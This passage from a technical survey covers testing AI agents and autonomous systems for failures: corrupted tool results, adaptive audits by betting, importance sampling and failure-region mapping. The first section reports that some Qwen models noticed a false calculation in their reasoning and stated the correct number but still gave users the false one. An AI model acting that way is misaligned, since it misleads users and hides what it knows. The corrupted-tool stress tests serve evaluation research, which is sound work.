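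| Tool | Corrupted result | All questions | Questions answered correctly without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | A plausible wrong answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Second language model that summarises documents | A false main claim | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Program that does calculations | A number wrong by up to a factor of two, sometimes with the wrong sign | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Even when the search results contained an unrelated answer, such as "11" for the chancellor's name, the models repeated it 12.6% of the time. Four stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, repeated plausible false search results in about half of cases. Newer versions have since replaced these four models.

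It is debatable whether repeating a search result should count as a failure. Agents search because their own knowledge may be out of date, so an agent that ignored every surprising result would be useless. The last column partly deals with this problem, and some questions avoid it because no later event can change their answers. For example, all 14 models could correctly name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several named a monkey, Albert II, after reading the corrupted results.

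It would be fairer to require the agent to warn the user when a result conflicts with its existing knowledge. When the models repeated false content in search and calculation runs, only 4.2% of their answers contained a warning. In the calculation runs of this kind, two Qwen models mentioned the conflict in their reasoning 88% to 96% of the time and stated the correct number 64% to 73% of the time, but still gave the user the false one. A tester who can read the reasoning can distinguish these cases from ones where the model did not detect the conflict, which need a different fix.

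*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* reports much better performance in tests that replaced one important tool result in the middle of a successful run and left all later results correct. Of the runs judged, 87.5% still reached the right answer, mostly without mentioning the false result. The two studies used different models and tasks, but the design of the fault probably explains much of the gap. Yang and colleagues chose one false answer for each question and wrote it into the search results, so further searches returned little that contradicted it, as with a source that is consistently wrong. Replacing a single result is more like having the agent read one outdated page.

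The same difference may explain why instructions helped so little with search. When six of the models were told to verify conflicting results with further tool calls, they repeated false calculations 30% of the time instead of 40%, but false search results still 70% of the time instead of 75%. Telling them to compare results with their own knowledge reduced the figure for search to 68%, but their accuracy with correct search results fell from 94% to 91%. Testers therefore also need runs with correct tool results, or they might approve an agent that has merely become more likely to reject any result, correct or not.

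### Training on the failures

Testers can train a model on the runs they collect. Li and colleagues first trained WebSailor's model on runs from their tests that had ended in right answers, then trained it further with right runs as good examples and wrong runs as bad ones. The share of questions it answered correctly all three times rose from 48.5% to 54.5% on FRAMES, a set of 824 English questions, and from 60.4% to 69.6%, or 21 more questions, on FRAMES-ZH. Neither set was part of the training data.

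The team did not train a second copy of the model on the same number of runs with unaltered questions, so the improvement may come entirely from additional practice at web research.

Yang and colleagues had less success training three models to resist false search results. The best method trained each model on pairs of responses to the same false result, rewarding the response that resisted it. For one Qwen model, this lowered the rate of repeating false results from 83.1% to 78.4%, but accuracy when the results were correct also fell, from 92.8% to 91.1%. The reductions for the other two models were smaller. Another method, which rewarded right answers whether or not the search results were correct, made two of the three models repeat false results slightly more often.

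These experiments at least measured the behaviour that the training was meant to change, whereas Li and colleagues tested their retrained model only on ordinary questions. Its higher scores show that it became more accurate and consistent on those questions. To find out whether it also became more robust, they would have to test it on altered questions that it had not seen in training.

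## What a small, adaptively chosen set of tests can prove

The commercial truck planner had no collisions in 2,000 random simulated runs, which limits how high its failure rate can be. Guided searches chose their runs for danger, so those runs set no such limit. Most methods for finding failures are adaptive in this way, using earlier results to choose the next test. Testers who use these methods still want to draw a conclusion about the whole system, often from only a few dozen results.

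### What a clean series proves

Suppose that a system fails in a share p of its runs and that the runs are independent. The chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) = −3.00. When p is small, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this formula to surgeons for n above 30. A surgeon who has performed 60 operations without a certain complication can rule out only a risk above 5%.

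For the truck, the bound is 3/2,000, or 0.15%. If the planner's true collision rate were higher than that, fewer than one in 20 such series would be free of collisions. The one-in-20 figure is a frequency across series, so it doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.15%.

The bound holds only for the conditions from which the tester drew the runs, and only if the runs are independent. If a tester runs 20 scenarios 100 times each, and the outcome depends almost entirely on the scenario, the 2,000 runs provide little more evidence than 20 independent runs, and the bound is about 14%. A test oracle that misses half of all failures doubles the bound to 6/n. If the developers change the software, earlier runs no longer count toward n.

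### Why a search does not yield a failure rate

Sitorus and colleagues mention two grounds for considering a system safe: a finite search has found no failure, or the estimated probability of failure is below an acceptable limit. Applying 3/n to a search that found no failure does not show that the probability is below the limit.

Suppose users ask a chatbot 10,000 questions equally often, and it always gets 100 of them wrong. Its failure rate is 1%, so 200 random questions will contain about two failures. A search that keeps asking questions similar to earlier failures might find 80 in 200, or 40%. Another search might ask only easy questions and find none. Applying 3/n to its 200 successes gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the failure rate. That bound happens to be true, but the search would have produced the same 200 successes if the chatbot got 3,000 of the questions it didn't ask wrong.

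Software testers face the same problem in fuzzing. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) asks how likely the next generated input is to expose a vulnerability when the previous n have exposed none. *STADS* (2018) estimates this risk from the rate at which a fuzzer still discovers new behaviour. Most of its methods assume that the chance of generating each kind of input stays roughly constant, which is false for a fuzzer that uses earlier results to choose new inputs. The paper calls the resulting error "adaptive sampling bias" and finds that it is large at the start of a campaign and shrinks as discoveries become rarer. Even a perfect estimate would apply only to the fuzzer's next input, and customers may send quite different inputs.

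### Two claims that an adaptive audit can test

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, give up on the average and test two other claims. They write V(S) for the system's average score on a subgroup S of inputs, μ(S) for the share of all inputs that belong to S, q for the lowest acceptable score and ε for the smallest subgroup that matters. The robustness claim is that

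V(S) ≥ q for every S with μ(S) ≥ ε.

The auditor's claim concerns the auditor's own strategy, which picks a subgroup S_t for each test t. It states that by test m at the latest, the strategy will have settled on subgroups that perform too badly:

for some τ ≤ m, V(S_t) < q for every t ≥ τ.

The system fails the audit if the results refute the robustness claim, and passes if they refute the auditor's claim. If they refute neither, the audit is inconclusive.

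The robustness claim is stricter than it looks, because a subgroup can be any set of inputs that is large enough, however odd. For example, with q = 0.9 and ε = 5%, a system that always gives the same answer to the same input can be wrong on at most 0.5% of all inputs. This is because some subgroup containing 5% of the inputs would include all its errors, and at most a tenth of that subgroup may be errors.

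### Evidence by betting

The test of the robustness claim works like a series of bets against it. The auditor starts with one unit of play money. Before each test, the auditor chooses a subgroup and draws a random input from it. After the test, the auditor multiplies the money by the probability of the result under an alternative score, divided by its probability under the threshold score.

With a threshold of 0.9 and an alternative of 0.7, a failure multiplies the money by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and a success multiplies it by 0.7/0.9 = 7/9. If the subgroup performs at exactly 0.9, the expected multiplier is

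0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 0.3 + 0.7 = 1,

so the bet is fair. At a score of 0.95 the expected multiplier is 0.89, and the auditor loses on average. As long as the robustness claim is true, no choice of subgroup offers a profitable bet. A large sum is therefore evidence against the claim, and Zhou and colleagues reject it when the money reaches 20.

Three failures in a row are enough, since 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. A more ordinary series might run as follows.

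| Test | Result | Money afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | 0.78 |
| 2 | Failure | 2.33 |
| 3 | Failure | 7.00 |
| 4 | Success | 5.44 |
| 5 | Failure | 16.33 |
| 6 | Failure | 49.00 |

A tester who runs an ordinary significance test after every result and stops at the first significant one will eventually reject even a true claim. Betting avoids this problem. If the robustness claim is true, every bet is fair or losing, so an auditor who starts with one unit will end with at most one on average, whatever the plan for stopping. Suppose the auditor plans to stop on reaching 20 units. If that happened more than 5% of the time, those cases alone would bring the average above 0.05 × 20 = 1, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. This limit holds however the auditor picks the next subgroup, whether from all the earlier results, a hunch or an algorithm.

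Evidence builds up faster the worse the subgroup scores. With the multipliers above, the money typically takes about 20 tests to reach 20 if the subgroup scores 0.7, and about seven if it scores 0.5. A subgroup that scores 0.85 is also below the threshold, but the money shrinks in the long run because the bet on 0.7 is too aggressive.

The auditor also loses money while searching for a failure mode. After 20 successes in healthy subgroups, the money is down to 0.007, and the auditor needs eight failures in a row instead of three. To reduce this problem, Zhou and colleagues suggest adjusting the alternative score to fit earlier results and holding back part of the money for bets that begin later. Using both gave the best chance of detecting a failure mode.

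### What the experiments found

The main experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions and simulated a model's answers by giving each combination of subject and level its own chance of a right answer. The threshold was 0.85, and a failure mode had to cover at least 5% of inputs. The worst simulated model scored only 25% to 40% on chemistry. The adaptive auditor used small neural networks to predict which questions the model would get wrong, then tested it on those.

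Zhou and colleagues report that such tests can sometimes reach a conclusion with as few as 20 observations. An auditor who already knew where the weakness was could reach one with 15 to 25, but an auditor who has to look for it will usually need more. The simulated weakness was also easy to find because it was in chemistry, which made up 187 of the 448 questions. It lowered the worst model's average over all questions to below 75%, so a plain random sample would have exposed it too.

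The team then audited a real system, in which a language model extracts details such as housing problems and drug use from clinical notes. The data contained 2,268 comparisons with human annotators, spread evenly over 28 categories. Overall agreement was 88%, but it ranged from 58% to 100% between categories, and 11 categories fell below the threshold of 0.83. Using the text of the notes and queries, the adaptive auditor learned to test the weak categories more often. It detected the problem more often than the non-adaptive strategies, except for one that was given the weak categories in advance. Under the literal definition, the robustness claim was false from the start, because the 12% of comparisons in which the system disagreed with the annotators form a subgroup of more than 5% of the data with a score of zero.

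### When a passed audit means something

Passing a system takes longer than failing it because the auditor's claim allows m tests for finding a failure mode, and an auditor who has found nothing by test 30 may still find one at test 35. Zhou and colleagues prove that before test m, no valid procedure can pass a deserving system at a rate higher than the procedure's permitted rate of false passes. The bets against the auditor's claim therefore start at test m, and they now pay out when the system succeeds.

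Suppose m is 40, the threshold is 0.9 and the alternative is 0.95. Each success multiplies the money by 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06, and each failure halves it. The money reaches 20 after 56 successes in a row, so the system can pass at test 95 at the earliest.

A pass means only that this auditor's strategy did not settle on a failing subgroup. It shows robustness only if the strategy would have found a failing subgroup had one existed. Zhou and colleagues call a strategy asymptotically consistent if its choices end up below the threshold whenever such a subgroup exists. They prove that for these strategies, as m grows without limit, the auditor's claim is false exactly when the robustness claim is true, so in that limit a pass certifies the system.

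The proof doesn't establish how large m has to be for a particular system. A strategy that needs 10,000 tests to find the failure mode is still consistent, but a pass after 95 tests is no evidence that the failure mode is absent. The audit's own results can't show whether the strategy was good enough, because a long run of successes could mean either that the system is robust or that the auditor chose the tests badly.

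In the experiments, some auditors sampled evenly from known groups of questions or fixed their plan after practising on 30 extra questions, and they often passed models that had a failure mode. These passes were mathematically correct because the strategies had not found the failure mode, but a customer would take them to mean that the model had none. When a model had no failure mode, the better auditors needed considerably more tests to pass it.

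One way to judge an auditor is to plant a known weakness in a copy of the system and measure how often and how soon the auditor finds it. The result applies to weaknesses like the planted one. Zhou and colleagues leave measuring auditor quality to future work.

### Inputs that a search has crafted

The betting argument requires the auditor to draw each input at random from the chosen subgroup. Many searches in this field don't do that. AST, for example, constructs one particular sequence of disturbances because it leads to a likely failure.

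Suppose a system can receive 100,000 equally common inputs and always fails on 100 of them. The worst possible subgroup of 5,000 inputs contains all 100 failures and still scores 98%, so the robustness claim is true for a threshold of 0.9. But a good search may find three failures in a row, in which case the money reaches 27 and the auditor rejects a true claim. These failures show that the system can fail, but not that it performs badly on any large subgroup.

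Zhou and colleagues partly acknowledge the problem. For inputs written by a person or a language model, they advise describing the result in terms of how the inputs were generated. A subgroup that fails may then make up less than ε of actual use, and a pass applies only to the generator's skewed distribution of users.

The paper's main experiment also departs from its theory. In the version with a fixed set of questions, the auditor usually picked the question with the lowest predicted score instead of drawing at random from the worst 5%. The experiment could hardly have revealed any harm from this, because in the simulated model without a failure mode, every question had at least an 85% chance of a correct answer. Even the most selective choice of questions therefore gave the auditor no advantage.

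A tester can close the gap by separating the search from the bets. If a search finds that a car's interior camera misses a black seat belt on a black shirt, the tester defines the subgroup "dark belt on dark clothing" and estimates how common it is. The tester then draws fresh scenes at random from that subgroup, and only these count as bets. The search results can guide the choice of subgroup without affecting the guarantee. This doesn't help with very rare failures, because the frequency of a subgroup that occurs once in a million flights is far below any practical ε.

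### Weighting the results of a search

Some methods do recover an average failure rate from a search. The most direct is importance sampling, which gives each result the weight

w(x) = P(x) / Q(x),

where P(x) is the probability of input x in use and Q(x) is the probability with which the tester chose it. Suppose that night scenes make up 1% of driving but half of 100 tests, and that the car fails in 10 of the 50 night tests and in none by day. The raw failure share is 10%. Each night failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the corrected estimate is 10 × 0.02 / 100, or 0.2%.

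*Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, warns that such estimates become unstable when a few items have very large weights. If the search chose day scenes with a probability of 0.001, a single failure by day would have a weight of 990 and dominate the estimate. The standard protection is to draw a fixed share of the tests from ordinary use. If that share is half, no weight can exceed 2. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) proves that the weighted estimate then remains correct on average even if the search changes its sampling probabilities after every result, and gives bounds that allow the tester to stop at any time.

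Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, used weighting to measure very low failure rates in language models. Measuring a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error one-tenth as large takes about ten million random runs. The team generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school maths problems by changing names and numbers, and counted a failure when most of a model's repeated answers were wrong. They first sampled all values with equal probability, then over ten rounds shifted the sampling towards values that occurred in failures.

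This worked because the failures were concentrated. In a problem about coloured juggling balls, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b model involved the fraction 2/7. On its best problem, the search needed 156 times fewer runs than random testing for the same precision. The saving was at most about 17 times on every other problem, and it almost vanished where a model failed more often and less predictably. The estimates also distinguished models that an ordinary benchmark would rank as equal. On one problem, gpt-oss-20b failed in 0.025% of cases and Qwen2.5-Math-7B in 0.061%.

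Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive an upper bound that is valid for a limited number of weighted runs. They first search for the region where a controller fails, then draw a share α of the N test runs from that region and the rest from ordinary use. With a confidence of 1 − β, the failure probability is at most

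Z̄ + √(2V log(2/β) / N) + 7 log(2/β) / (3(N − 1)(1 − α)),

where Z̄ is the weighted failure rate and V is the variance of the weighted results. For a simulated quadrotor drone with a true failure rate of about 1.37%, a million runs gave a bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% for the same number of random runs. The bound is less attractive when nothing fails. The first two terms are then zero, and at 95% confidence and the paper's α of 0.15 the last is about 10/N, three times as high as the bound from plain random testing.

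Weighting requires the tester to know both probabilities for every input. A tester rarely knows how likely users are to ask a question that a language model has written, so the method suits simulators much better than chatbots.

### Mapping the regions that fail

*PART-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) estimates how much of the input space leads to failure instead of weighting individual results. Its algorithm needs a graded measure of safety that is positive when a run is safe and negative when it fails.

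1. It divides the space of inputs into boxes and runs some tests in each.
2. In each box, it fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the safety margin at untested points and how uncertain each prediction is.
3. If even the pessimistic predictions for a box are positive, it classifies the box as safe. If even the optimistic ones are negative, it classifies the box as failing.
4. It splits the undecided boxes and tests them further. It also keeps testing the classified boxes and reopens them if new results contradict the verdict.

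The team tried Part-X on a simulated F-16 with an automatic ground-avoidance system. The inputs were the aircraft's three starting angles, and a run failed if the aircraft hit the ground within 15 seconds. For each starting altitude, they ran 50 Part-X searches of 5,000 simulations each, and another 50 sets of 5,000 with random inputs.

| Starting altitude (feet) | Part-X searches that found a crash | Random searches that found a crash | Part-X estimate of the failing share |
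|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 0.069% |
| 2,338 | 35 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 0.0005% |
| 2,338.4 | 4 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0.0003% |
| 2,338.5 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0.0003% |
| 2,350 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0.0000004% |
| 2,400 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 |

At 2,338.5 feet no search found a crash, yet the estimate stayed above zero because some runs cleared the ground by less than a foot. Counting only crashes would not have revealed these near misses. At 2,350 feet, the 250,000 random runs without a crash give a bound of 3/250,000, or 0.0012%. The upper confidence limit from Part-X is 250 times lower.

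Part-X gets this extra precision from its assumptions. The safety margin must vary smoothly within each region, the statistical model must fit, and the same input must always give the same result. Part-X could miss a narrow strip of failures between the tested points, like the one that crashed the modified Husky rover. Pedrielli and colleagues mistakenly interpret the failing share as the probability that a failing input exists. At 2,300 feet, failing inputs certainly exist, and they make up 0.069% of the starting angles. That share would be the probability of a crash only if all the starting angles were equally likely in flight.

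### Searching with a cheap substitute

*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for systems that are too expensive to test often. The method pairs the target system with a cheap proxy, such as a simulator, and uses a few tests of the target to correct the proxy's predictions. It then prioritises scenarios that are likely to make the target fail and that differ from those already tried.

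In one experiment, the target was a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, and the proxy was a simulation. With 30 tests of the target, about 60% of the method's scenarios caused failures, compared with 50% for a rival search. About 20% caused severe failures, while the rival search found none. The team repeated this experiment only twice. Across all the tasks, the method found up to twice as many failures as the alternatives. The proxy helped less when its results were weakly related to the target's, as in a test of driving software.

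Parashar and colleagues say they don't aim to estimate an overall rate, so the 60% describes the results of their search, not how often the robot fails overall. Testers who also need a rate can reserve part of their budget for random runs. If the truck team had made only 1,000 random runs, again without a collision, the bound would have risen from 0.15% to 0.3%, and they could have used the other 1,000 runs to search for failures.
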